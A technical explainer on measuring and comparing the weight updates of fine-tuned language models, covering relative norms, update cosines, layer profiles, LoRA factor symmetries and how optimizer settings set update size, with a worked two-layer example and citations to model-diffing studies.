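# Comparing the weight updates of fine-tuned language models: relative norms, cosine similarity and layer profiles, and what they can say about capability loss

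## What is a weight update, and what is being compared?

A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers arranged in large matrices and set by training. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller body of data. The weight update is the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones, which gives the net change in each weight. Researchers often compare the updates of two fine-tuned copies of one model by size, by direction and layer by layer, usually to find out why one copy has lost an ability that the other has kept.

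### The weights of a transformer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a weight as the strength of a connection between two of a network's processing nodes. Most leading models arrange their weights in an architecture called the transformer. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It starts by looking up each token's row in the embedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row is a vector, often several thousand numbers long.

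These vectors pass through a stack of layers, commonly a few dozen. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them, so the vector at each position is a running sum (interpretability researchers call it the residual stream). After the last layer, another matrix, the output head, turns each vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logits determine the probabilities for the next token. Some models use the same matrix for the embedding and the output head.

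Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) part. Attention moves information between positions. It computes a query W_q·x, a key W_k·x and a value W_v·x from the vector x at each position. The match between one position's query and an earlier position's key determines how much of the earlier position's value the later one receives. A fourth matrix, W_o, maps the collected values back into the running sum. W_q, W_k, W_v and W_o are the layer's q, k, v and o matrices.

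The MLP works on each position by itself. In the design most open-weight (downloadable) models now use, it has three matrices:

MLP(x) = W_down · ( σ(W_gate·x) ⊙ (W_up·x) )

W_up and W_gate each map x to a longer vector with one entry per hidden unit. The W_gate vector passes through a nonlinear function σ and then multiplies the W_up vector entry by entry (⊙). W_down maps the product back to the original length.

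In each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, the four attention matrices together hold about 42 million weights and the three MLP matrices about 176 million. A number computed over a whole layer therefore depends more on the MLP than on attention, unless the individual attention weights changed much more.

### Fine-tuning, regimes and updates

Developers first train a model on a very large amount of general text, and the *International AI Safety Report* calls the result of this pre-training stage a base model. In a comparison of weight updates, "base model" instead means the checkpoint (the saved set of weights) from which both fine-tuned copies started, which may well be a finished chat model.

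Several methods of fine-tuning will come up. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with the desired responses. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, write its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as

L = −Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y_<t)

where x is the prompt, y_t is token number t of the response and y_<t stands for the response tokens before it. The loss is high when the model gives the example's tokens a low probability. Preference training works from pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Its best-known version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one and uses a frozen copy of the starting model as the point of reference. In reinforcement learning (RL) the model generates its own responses, and training strengthens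 those that earn a reward, which may come from human judgements or from an automatic check such as whether a program runs. Distillation trains a model to reproduce the outputs of another model, the teacher.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) determines which numbers are trained, and developers can combine it with any of these methods. It freezes each base matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows, so that the fine-tuned matrix is W + s·BA for a fixed scaling s. The rank r is usually small, and it limits how varied the update can be because every row of the update is a combination of the r rows of A. The merged LoRA update is the product s·BA, which has the same shape as W.

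A fine-tuning regime is a combination of data, loss, optimizer settings (especially the learning rate), trainable parameters and number of steps. Two SFT runs on the same data with different learning rates belong to different regimes. The update is ΔW_A = W_A − W_base for regime A and ΔW_B = W_B − W_base for regime B, where W can be the weights of a single matrix, a layer or the whole model.

### Why the two models need a common base

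Subtracting one matrix from another pairs the entries by position, row 17 and column 300 with row 17 and column 300. That makes sense only if the position does the same job in both models, and nothing in the architecture guarantees it. Take one MLP and shuffle its hidden units: reorder the rows of W_gate and W_up in the same way, and the columns of W_down to match. If P is the matrix that does the shuffling, the new MLP computes

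W_down·Pᵀ · ( σ(P·W_gate·x) ⊙ (P·W_up·x) )

Since σ acts on each entry separately, P moves out of the bracket and cancels with Pᵀ, so the new matrices give the same output as the old ones for every input. Yet subtracting the old matrices from the new ones entry by entry gives a large difference. Two models pre-trained from different random starting weights have no common numbering of units, so the difference between their weights has no useful interpretation.

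Fine-tuned copies of one base model inherit its numbering. They also tend to stay remarkably close to it in parameter space, according to earlier work cited in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025).

The tensors (the stored arrays of weights) must also match in name, shape and meaning. Mismatches are fairly common. Developers add rows to the embedding matrix when they introduce new special tokens, and some software stores q, k and v as a single fused array. A LoRA adapter stores its update as two factors, which have to be multiplied together first. A copy in lower numerical precision contains rounding differences that don't come from training.

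The update also depends on which ancestor is subtracted. Suppose both regimes started from a chat model, but an analyst subtracts the pretrained model that the chat model came from. The results are C + ΔW_A and C + ΔW_B, where C is the chat-tuning update, and this shared term makes the two regimes' updates look more alike than they are. The choice of ancestor changes the size of each update and the angle between them, but not their difference, which is always W_A − W_B.

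### One regime loses a capability

Weight updates are usually compared when two training regimes, A and B, start from the same base model and both learn the new task, but B's model gets worse at something the base could do and A's does not. A capability loss here is a drop in measured performance on a task, relative to the base or to the other regime. The loss can be quite specific. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an SFT model that solved a polynomial problem correctly but wrote its answer with a capital R, although the prompt required lower case. More generally, the SFT models in that study improved on the task they were trained on but fell behind their parent models on general abilities such as instruction-following and multilingual understanding.

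Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that when RL and SFT reached similar performance on a new task, RL preserved the model's earlier abilities significantly better. The degree of forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and base models on the new task, which measures how far the probabilities a model gives to its outputs have shifted. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's does not measure this change in behaviour.

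With two such models on disk, the natural next step is to subtract the base from each and look for the place where B changed more. Three questions are easy to run together at this point:

1. Where did the weights move?
2. Which of the moved weights carry the loss?
3. Which feature of the training recipe produced it?

Subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned weights shows every place the weights changed, without running the model on a single prompt. If B's update is three times the size of A's in the last four layers, the lost ability still may not depend on those layers, because a small change elsewhere could have caused the loss. A claim that particular weights carry a behaviour, or its loss, is a localisation claim. Supporting it requires an intervention, such as restoring the base values in those four layers and measuring whether the ability returns. Even if it does, B's data,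 loss function, learning rate or longer training could explain why those layers moved so far. Finding out which requires training again with only one of these changed.

Work on RL and SFT shows why it matters to keep these apart. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) studies the internal carriers, comparing how well each method preserves the base model's circuits, the groups of attention heads and MLP layers that together perform some computation. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) studies the recipe. It disputes the common explanation that RL forgets less because it is on-policy, meaning that it trains on outputs sampled from the model's current version, while SFT trains on text from elsewhere. It reports that plain SFT can also learn a new task and keep the old abilities if its hyperparameters (the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate) are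 tuned for both goals. Tuning only for gains on the new task can cause severe forgetting, both in plain SFT and in an on-policy method that learns from demonstrations by self-distillation.

People who hold the two positions can agree on every measurement and still disagree about the cause, because RL and SFT runs usually differ in more than one way. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* itself mentions that GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, relies partly on conservative learning rates to keep the model from drifting. A comparison between a GRPO run and an ordinary SFT run may therefore reflect the difference in learning rates as much as the difference in methods. Both would affect the weights, and subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones gives only their combined effect.

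### Model diffing

Comparing weight updates is one branch of what interpretability researchers call model diffing, the study of a fine-tuned model through its differences from the model it came from. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the idea, as far as they know, to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. Just as a software reviewer reads only the lines that changed since the last version, a safety reviewer might examine only what has changed since a model already in use. An early published description is evhub's forum post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), written when Olah led the Clarity team. It gives the aim as finding what differs between models "from the point of view of high-level concepts and abstractions".

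Goel and colleagues say that weight differences, which they call "weight diffs", are not generally interpretable, so they train a model to describe them in words. *Diff Mining* (2026) instead compares the two models' logits on the same text and ranks the tokens whose scores fine-tuning changed most. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, use "model diffing" for methods that automatically find systematic differences in behaviour.

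Much of the work on comparing models concerns activations, the vectors a model computes as it processes a text. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features shared by two models and features specific to one, on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Out of a million features, between four and five thousand were specific to each model, and most of those were not immediately interpretable. Crosscoders match features by when they are active, so they can compare models that have no common ancestor. Subtracting weights requires a common ancestor because it matches units by their position in the network.

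Activation differences also depend on the input, and weight differences do not. Consider one matrix W that receives a vector x in the base model. After fine-tuning the matrix is W + ΔW and its input has become x + δ, because earlier layers have changed as well. The change in its output is

(W + ΔW)(x + δ) − Wx = ΔW·x + (W + ΔW)·δ

The first term comes from this matrix's own update and the second from changes earlier in the network. A layer whose weights did not change can therefore show a large activation difference, so a plot of activations and a plot of weight changes can seem to show the model changing in different places.

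Minder and colleagues show that activations can reveal what a model was fine-tuned on, which raw weights do not. They studied 33 models, each fine-tuned on something narrow, such as false facts about cake baking, risky financial advice, number sequences that instil a love of cats, or a word-guessing game. They ran each model and its counterpart from before that training on 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the training data. They then took the difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer and averaged it separately for each of the first five tokens. When they translated the averaged difference into tokens, the cake model's included words such as "Culinary". When they added the difference back into a model's activations during generation, its output became more like the fine-tuning data.

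The researchers gave the activation differences to a GPT-5 agent, which could send each model five prompts and had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. It identified the broad objective for 91% of the models, while the best agent without the activation differences managed 39% with fifty prompts. The researchers suspect that overfitting causes the trace in the activations, because every training sample shares one theme and a constant shift towards that theme lowers the loss. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace, though it sometimes weakened the false facts the training was meant to instil.

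Broad fine-tuning in the style of chat training left little or no trace of this kind. This matters for regimes A and B, whose training data may be much more varied than a set of documents about cake. Subtracting the weights in such regimes still gives a number for every matrix, but not a description of what changed.

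## How are relative norms, cosines and layer profiles calculated?

Nearly all the common measures of two weight updates come from four sums. For one matrix W of the base model, with updates ΔW_A and ΔW_B, the sums are

N = Σ W_ij²

E_A = Σ (ΔW_A)_ij²

E_B = Σ (ΔW_B)_ij²

D = Σ (ΔW_A)_ij · (ΔW_B)_ij

Each sum runs over every entry of the matrix. N, E_A and E_B are squared Frobenius norms. The Frobenius norm of a matrix, ‖W‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which equals the length of the vector formed by listing all its entries. The squared norm of an update is called its energy, as in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026). D is the dot product of the two updates.

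A script can calculate the sums one matrix at a time and then add them up. Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, stack an adapter's updates to all its matrices into one long vector, and the dot product of two such vectors is the sum of the dot products for the separate matrices. Norms and cosines do not add in this way. For example, if the updates to two matrices have norms 3 and 4, their joint norm is √(9 + 16) = 5.

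### The procedure

1. Load the base and the two fine-tuned checkpoints and convert every weight to fp32, the ordinary 32-bit number format. Developers often release weights in 16-bit formats, whose rounding can hide part of a small update. Weights in a compressed (quantised) format need converting back to plain numbers first.
2. Match the tensors by name and shape, and list any tensor without a partner. If one copy has extra embedding rows for new tokens, compare only the shared rows. If the embedding and the output head are the same matrix, count it once.
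3. Check that both copies descend from this base.
4. Multiply out any LoRA adapter to get its full-size update, including the scaling s.
5. Subtract the base matrix from each fine-tuned matrix.
6. Compute N, E_A, E_B and D for each matrix, and save them with the layer number and the type of matrix (q, k, v, o, gate, up or down). The running totals are safer in 64-bit, because a sum of a hundred million tiny squares loses accuracy in fp32.
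7. Add the saved sums by layer, by type and over the whole model, and only then take square roots and ratios.

The results also depend on which tensors are included. Altaf measures the seven attention and MLP matrices of each layer and leaves out the embeddings and the output head. Other studies include the normalisation vectors, which hold very few weights but count as much as any other tensor in an unweighted average.

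### Why LoRA factors have to be multiplied out

An analyst with two LoRA adapters might be tempted to compare B with B and A with A. The result would be meaningless, because many different pairs of factors give the same update. For any invertible r × r matrix G,

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

If G flips every sign, the new factors are −B and −A. The two adapters produce the same fine-tuned model, even though the cosine between B and −B is −1. Multiplying B by ten and dividing A by ten also leaves the update unchanged but makes B's norm ten times larger. *GPart* (2026) calls this the scale symmetry of LoRA.

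Other calculations on the factors run into the same trouble. An adapter of rank r is a sum of r components, each made from one column of B and one row of A, and deleting a component looks like a natural test of its importance. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the deletion can change the product by any amount from its smallest nonzero singular value upwards, depending only on which pair of factors happens to represent the update. Averaging is no better. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that

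½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) ≠ ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)

because the left side contains the cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which belong to neither adapter.

Comparing the products avoids all this, and it doesn't require writing out the full matrices. The dot product of two merged LoRA updates is

⟨s₁B₁A₁, s₂B₂A₂⟩ = s₁s₂ · Σ (B₁ᵀB₂) ⊙ (A₁A₂ᵀ)

where the sum runs over the entries of an r × r matrix. At rank 16 that is 256 entries, against nearly 17 million in a full 4,096 × 4,096 update. Setting both adapters to the same one gives the energy.

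If training continued from an existing adapter, the update is the new product B·A minus the old one. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of a language model trained to play chess, computes it as s(B_new·A_new − B_old·A_old).

### Relative norm, energy and root-mean-square change

The relative update norm divides the size of the update by the size of the weights it changes:

ρ = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖ = √(E / N)

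For a layer or a whole model, E and N are the totals over its matrices. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) defines the measure this way, as one ratio over all the adapted tensors and "not an average of per-tensor ratios". Its models had a ρ of about 3 × 10⁻⁵, so the released weights moved by about 0.003% of the original norm. The denominator covers only the matrices that received an adapter, and dividing by the norm of the whole model would give a smaller number for the same update. If one regime trained every weight and the other only the q and v matrices, both ratios therefore need the same set of matrices in the denominator.

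Pooling the sums and averaging the ratios can give quite different answers. The pooled ratio satisfies

ρ² = Σ_l N_l·ρ_l² / Σ_l N_l

so a layer with large base weights counts for more. A plain mean of the ρ_l gives every layer the same say. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) keeps the ratios separate and reports one per layer, which is a layer profile.

Energy gives a different profile, in which each layer or type of matrix has a share of the total, because energies add. *The Weight of Silence* reports these shares for 150 steps of reinforcement learning on a LoRA adapter for Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Across 280 matrices, 86.2% of the update energy was in the MLP and 13.8% in attention, with 56.5% in W_gate alone. The paper concludes that the change concentrates in the MLP, specifically in W_gate.

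Those shares need to be compared with the share of weights in each place. In Qwen3-14B the three MLP matrices hold about 81% of the weights of the seven types, so an update that moved every weight equally would put 81% of its energy there. W_gate holds 27% of the weights but has more than twice that share of the energy. The figures therefore support the claim about W_gate much better than the claim about the MLP as a whole.

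Root-mean-square (RMS) change makes this correction directly. For a matrix with n weights it is ‖ΔW‖/√n, which measures how far a typical weight moved. By this measure, the MLP weights in the chess model moved only about 1.2 times as far as the attention weights. Unlike the relative norm, RMS change doesn't account for how large the weights were to begin with.

### Cosine and distance

The update cosine compares directions:

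cos(ΔW_A, ΔW_B) = D / √(E_A · E_B)

The cosine of two updates is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Doubling the size of either update does not change it. Unrelated updates with millions of entries normally have cosines near zero, so interpreting a small value requires a baseline.

Two weight updates can have similar norms but point in different directions. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026), a study of models that search videos, computes both the norm and the cosine over whole updates. Adding a loss term called the keep loss changed the direction of the weight update but left its size about the same. If we compared only the norms, the extra term would seem to have done almost nothing.

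Together, the two norms and the cosine also give the distance between the fine-tuned models. Let θ stand for all of a model's weights in one vector and Δ for its whole update. Since both models share a base, θ_A − θ_B = Δ_A − Δ_B. Squaring every entry and adding gives E_A + E_B − 2D, which is

‖θ_A − θ_B‖² = ‖Δ_A‖² + ‖Δ_B‖² − 2‖Δ_A‖‖Δ_B‖·cos(Δ_A, Δ_B)

This is the law of cosines. A distance can be large because one regime moved much further than the other or because both moved moderately in different directions, so the distance alone is not enough to tell which happened.

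In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B with LoRA to rate conversations, either on ratings alone or on ratings with written explanations. For each matrix type, they calculated the Frobenius norm of the difference between the two models' weights. They then divided the norms for each dataset by the largest, so the matrix type that differed most scored 1. This was W_q in 12 of 18 cases, and they concluded that explanations mainly affect which tokens the model attends to and how information passes through the MLP's gates.

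The scaling removes the absolute size of the differences, and the scores don't account for the size of the base weights or the number of weights in each matrix. The number of weights can change the ranking. In Mistral 7B, W_q has four times as many weights as W_k. In the first dataset, W_q scored 1.00 and W_k scored 0.77. If these are norms of merged updates, the typical weight in W_k changed about 1.5 times as much as the typical weight in W_q.

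### How the layers combine into one cosine

Suppose layer l has update norms a_l and b_l in the two regimes, and the cosine between its updates is c_l. Its dot product is a_l·b_l·c_l, and since dot products and energies add, the cosine for the whole model is

cos = Σ_l a_l·b_l·c_l / ( √(Σ_l a_l²) · √(Σ_l b_l²) )

Each layer's cosine therefore counts in proportion to the product of its two update norms. A layer that either regime barely changed has almost no influence, even if its two updates point in nearly the same direction.

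This isn't quite an ordinary weighted mean, because the denominator is at least as large as the sum of the weights a_l·b_l (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The formula splits into two factors:

cos = [ Σ a_l·b_l·c_l / Σ a_l·b_l ] × [ Σ a_l·b_l / ( √(Σ a_l²) · √(Σ b_l²) ) ]

The left factor is the weighted mean of the layer cosines. The right factor is the cosine between the two lists of layer norms, and it equals 1 only if both regimes' norms are distributed across the layers in the same proportions. The global cosine can therefore be below 1 even if the two regimes' updates point in the same direction in every layer.

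A two-layer model shows how much these choices matter. The base weights have norm 10 in layer 1 and 2 in layer 2. The updates have norms 0.5 and 0.4 in regime A, and 0.5 and 0.1 in regime B. The cosine between the two regimes' updates is 0.1 in layer 1 and 0.9 in layer 2. All other values in the table are calculated from these numbers.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base norm | 10 | 2 | 10.2 |
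| A's update norm | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| B's update norm | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.51 |
| A's relative norm | 5% | 20% | 6.3% |
| B's relative norm | 5% | 5% | 5.0% |
| A's share of energy | 61% | 39% | 100% |
| B's share of energy | 96% | 4% | 100% |
| Dot product | 0.025 | 0.036 | 0.061 |
| Cosine | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| Distance between A and B | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.74 |

Regime A moved layer 1 more in absolute terms and layer 2 more in relative terms. Plots of update norms and relative norms would therefore peak at different layers, though both would be correct. For the whole model, A's pooled relative norm is 6.3%, while the plain mean of its two layer ratios is 12.5%.

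The global cosine is 0.061 / (0.640 × 0.510) = 0.19. The plain mean of the layer cosines is 0.50, so a paper could describe the same two updates as nearly unrelated or moderately similar, depending on which figure it reports. Weighting each layer's cosine by a_l·b_l, which is 0.25 for layer 1 and 0.04 for layer 2, gives a mean of 0.21. Multiplying this by 0.89, the factor for the mismatch between the two layer profiles, gives the global cosine. The strong agreement in layer 2 gets little weight because B hardly moved there.

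The squared distance is 0.41 + 0.26 − 2 × 0.061 = 0.548, and the distance is its square root, 0.74. The two fine-tuned models are further from each other than either is from the base, which is common when the cosine is low and the updates are similar in size.

With real models, the two ways of combining cosines sometimes agree. *The Weight of Silence* compares its reinforcement learning update with one from a separate run that used the same reward but reasoned in words. The whole-adapter cosine is 0.034, and the plain mean over the 280 matrices is 0.031. The layer profile shows a difference that neither number captures, with a mean cosine of 0.052 over the first 27 layers and −0.011 over the last 13. The two runs started from different checkpoints of the same model, so the comparison is slightly less direct than one between two updates from a common base.

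It would help if researchers published N, E_A, E_B and D for every matrix, because readers could then recompute the profile or the global figure with whichever rule they prefer. The table would be tiny compared with the model.

### The cosine between whole weight matrices

Some studies calculate a cosine between the base weights and the fine-tuned weights, without subtracting anything. The result is almost always close to 1. Suppose the update is at right angles to the base matrix, so that ⟨W, ΔW⟩ = 0. Then

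cos(W, W + ΔW) = ‖W‖² / (‖W‖ · ‖W + ΔW‖) = 1 / √(1 + ρ²)

since ‖W + ΔW‖² = ‖W‖² + ‖ΔW‖². At ρ = 0.13, which is a large update for ordinary chat training, the cosine is about 0.992. At ρ = 0.015 it is 0.9999. The direction of the update makes little difference either: for any ρ below 1 the cosine cannot fall below √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.9915 at ρ = 0.13.

Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, provides a good illustration. Wang compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions, from Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Mistral and Gemma 2, with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. For each transformer block (a layer, in the terms used so far), Wang took the mean cosine and the mean relative distance over its tensors. The abstract reports a cosine above 0.99 and a relative distance below 0.13, and describes fine-tuning of this kind as changing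 every tensor while preserving the structure of the blocks. (The detailed results give 0.156 for Llama 3.2 1B, so the limit of 0.13 doesn't hold for all eight.)

The cosine adds very little to the distance in Wang's results. The mean relative distances range 26-fold, from 0.006 for Mistral 7B v0.3 to 0.156 for Llama 3.2 1B, while all the cosines lie between 0.990 and 1. For Llama 3.2 3B, with a mean distance of 0.110, the right-angle formula predicts a cosine of 0.994, and the measured blocks range from 0.991 to 0.995. Wang argues for reporting both measures, because a block can have a high cosine and a large distance "or vice versa". A high cosine can occur with a large distance, for instance when fine-tuning scales up a whole matrix, but a single matrix can't have a low cosine and a small distance, because a small distance guarantees a high cosine.

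A high cosine between the weights of two fine-tuned models is not evidence that their training regimes changed the weights in similar ways. If two updates each have a relative norm ρ of 5%, are orthogonal to the base weights and point in opposite directions, the cosine between the updates is −1, but the cosine between the fine-tuned weight matrices is (1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²), or 0.995. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) finds consistently high cosines between pretrained and fine-tuned weights and interprets this as a sign that fine-tuning modifies only a small subset of the representation space. The cosines support only the weaker claim that the updates were small compared with the weights.

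Other summaries of the full matrix are similarly insensitive. One is the effective rank of W, which measures how many independent directions the matrix uses. When Altaf added random noise of the same size as the real update, the effective rank hardly changed, even in a case where the noise cut the model's accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 60% to 5%. Earlier work had treated a similarly small change after post-training as a sign that post-training is superficial.

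The whole-weight cosine is useful for checking that two checkpoints have a common ancestor. Wang shuffled the hidden units of one MLP in Qwen2.5-1.5B without changing its output, and the cosine between its weights and those of the instruction-tuned version fell from about 1.000 to 0.002. The cosine therefore makes it easy to detect two models that number their units differently.

### Other ways of measuring the change

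Several papers divide by something other than the norm of the base weights. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) uses a "relative gap ratio",

σ = Σ|W − W′| / (Σ|W| + Σ|W′|)

where W′ is the fine-tuned matrix. It finds 0.00143 and 0.00136 for two models after reinforcement learning, against 0.00347 and 0.00944 for the same models after supervised fine-tuning. With both sets of weights in the denominator, a small change comes out at about half its size relative to the base alone. The ranking of two regimes survives this, but nobody should set the figures beside a ρ from another paper.

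Wang's results seem to contain the same factor of two. Of two models with heavy further training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B has the lower cosine (0.53, against 0.64 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B) but also the smaller distance (0.47, against 0.83). In a single matrix, a cosine of 0.53 requires a relative distance of at least 0.85. The 0.47 fits a symmetric ratio, ‖W − W′‖/(‖W‖ + ‖W′‖), much better, and Wang mentions a symmetric ratio in connection with another test.

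The gap ratio also uses absolute values instead of squares, which is the L1 convention. An update that moves 100 weights by 0.01 each and one that moves a single weight by 0.1 both have a Frobenius norm of 0.1, but their L1 norms are 1 and 0.1. L1 measures therefore count small changes spread over many weights more heavily, relative to a few large changes, than the Frobenius norm does.

The "L1" norm of a matrix can also mean either the sum of the absolute values of all its entries or the largest such sum over any one column, which is the standard L1 norm of a matrix treated as an operator. *How fine can fine-tuning be?* (Radiya-Dixit and Wang, 2020) compared BERT, an early transformer, before and after fine-tuning, and reported L1 distances between 0.1 and 3.3, against 20.0 for two independent random matrices of the same size. The value of 20.0 matches the column definition, since adding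 up the absolute differences over all 768 × 768 entries of such a random pair would give about 14,000.

Radiya-Dixit and Wang also measured the angle between the old and new weights. Deeper blocks had moved further by L1 distance but less by angle. For a small update at right angles to the base weights, the angle in radians is about ρ, so it is a relative measure, whereas L1 distance is absolute. Larger base weights in the deeper blocks would explain the opposite trends, as they do for layer 1 in the two-layer example.

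*TopoTuner* (2026) takes the mean of each weight's relative change, |Δw|/|w|. Weights near zero dominate this average, because a change of 0.0001 is 0.1% of a weight of 0.1 but 1,000% of a weight of 0.00001. For full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B on grade-school maths problems, *TopoTuner* reports a mean relative change of 26%. Wang's relative distance between the same base model and Meta's finished instruction-tuned version is 4.5%. Fine-tuning on one set of maths problems is unlikely to have moved the weights nearly six times as far as all of Meta's post-training, so most of the gap probably comes from the difference between the two measures. *TopoTuner* also counts the parameters that changed by more than 10⁻⁶, 27.5% in this case, which shows how widely the change spread but not its size.

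Singular values give a more detailed comparison. The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. The strengths are the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest, and their squares add up to the squared Frobenius norm. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, divide the update's singular values by those of the pretrained matrix, rank by rank:

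r_i = σ_i(ΔW) / σ_i(W)

The squared relative norm ρ² is the mean of the squared ratios r_i², weighted by σ_i(W)². Because it is an average, the relative norm can understate the strongest direction of the update, which r₁ measures. In Altaf's supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the top direction accounted for an average of 4.2% of the update's energy, compared with 2.2% for the top direction of the pretrained weights. Those averages imply that r₁ was roughly 1.4 times ρ.

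The ratio matches directions only by rank, so the update's strongest direction may be unrelated to W's. Yu and colleagues therefore also measure the cosine between the corresponding directions. In their language and vision models, a smaller r₁ generally meant that fine-tuning left the leading direction of the pretrained matrix in place. In some matrices, though, the update's top singular value was as large as the pretrained one, yet the leading direction barely turned because the update pointed almost exactly along it. Such a matrix would have a high relative norm even though fine-tuning had mostly changed the strength of an existing direction.

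## What besides the training data determines how large an update is?

The norm of an update depends on the learning rate, the number of training steps, which matrices are trained and the number format of the saved file, as well as on the training data. If regime B's update is twice as large as regime A's, B's data may have changed the model more, but B could also have used A's data and trained for four times as many steps.

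### Adam's step size

At each training step, the software computes a gradient for every weight, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. It then moves the weight the other way. In plain gradient descent the movement is the learning rate times the gradient, so weights with large gradients move further. Most fine-tuning of language models instead uses the optimizer Adam or its variant AdamW, where the change to a weight is

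Δw = −η · m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient were 100 times larger, m and √v would both be 100 times larger and the step would be the same. Each weight has its own m and v, so a matrix with tiny gradients can move as far as one with large gradients.

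What matters besides the learning rate is how consistent the gradients are. If a weight's gradient is the same at every step, m/√v is 1 and the weight moves by η each time. If the sign flips at random, the gradients mostly cancel in m and the weight takes smaller steps that partly undo each other. (AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which is called weight decay and can make unrelated updates look alike.)

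### Drift and wandering

A weight's total movement therefore has a steady part and a random part. Let f be the weight's average gradient divided by its root-mean-square gradient, so that f is 1 for a perfectly consistent gradient and 0 for pure noise. After T steps at a constant learning rate, the two parts are roughly

drift ≈ η · f · T

wandering ≈ η · √((1 − f²) · T)

Drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, and wandering in proportion to its square root. With f = 0.03, a weight has drifted about 3η and wandered about 10η after 100 steps, compared with 300η and 100η after 10,000. The two are equal after about 1/f² steps, which is about 1,100 here, so the update from a short run is mostly wandering unless the gradients are very consistent.

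Altaf's small fine-tuning runs provide a check on this. They used AdamW without weight decay, and after a short warm-up the learning rate fell from its peak to zero along a cosine curve. With that schedule, wandering alone should give an update to n weights a norm of about η·√(0.37·T·n). The table's expected norms use this formula, with 358 million measured weights for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 315 million for SmolLM2-360M, another small open model.

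| Run | Steps | Peak learning rate | Expected norm from wandering | Measured norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, instruction SFT | 1,840 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.9 | 10.4 |
| Qwen, Wikipedia text | 1,910 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.1 | 12.1 |
| Qwen, Python code | 680 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen, Python code, more steps | 1,820 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.9 | 10.1 |
| Qwen, DPO | 570 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 | 1.37 |
| Qwen, DPO with half the labels swapped | 570 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 | 1.37 |
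| SmolLM2, instruction SFT | 1,840 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.3 | 14.9 |
| SmolLM2, shuffled words | 2,090 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.9 | 20.8 |

For Qwen, the formula roughly predicts the relative sizes of the updates without using any information about the data. The norm of the code update grew by a factor of 1.6 when the number of steps grew by a factor of 2.7, whose square root is 1.64. The DPO update is 7.6 times smaller than the SFT update, and the formula predicts a ratio of 7.2 from DPO's lower learning rate and smaller number of steps. Because these training settings explain most of the difference, the smaller norm doesn't show that preference training is inherently gentler.

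The last Qwen row is a control in which Altaf swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random half of the pairs, which leaves no overall preference to learn. The control's update had the same norm as the update from training on real labels, but the model trained on real labels favoured the preferred response in 65% of about 190 new pairs, while the control did so in 51%, which is chance level.

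An update can contain structure even when its total size is about what wandering would produce. This is the case in the Qwen SFT run, where the strongest direction holds 6.6 times as much of the energy as it would in a random matrix. Wandering spreads over a very large number of directions, so it can account for most of the norm while drift in a few directions produces most of the useful change.

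The training data also affect the size of an update. SmolLM2's updates are 1.5 to 2.1 times as large as a random walk would predict, which suggests that its gradients pointed in more similar directions from step to step. Its largest update came from Wikipedia text with the words of each document in random order, and 21% of that update's energy was in a single direction. Altaf has no explanation for this, but steady drift along one direction would produce both the large size and the concentration.

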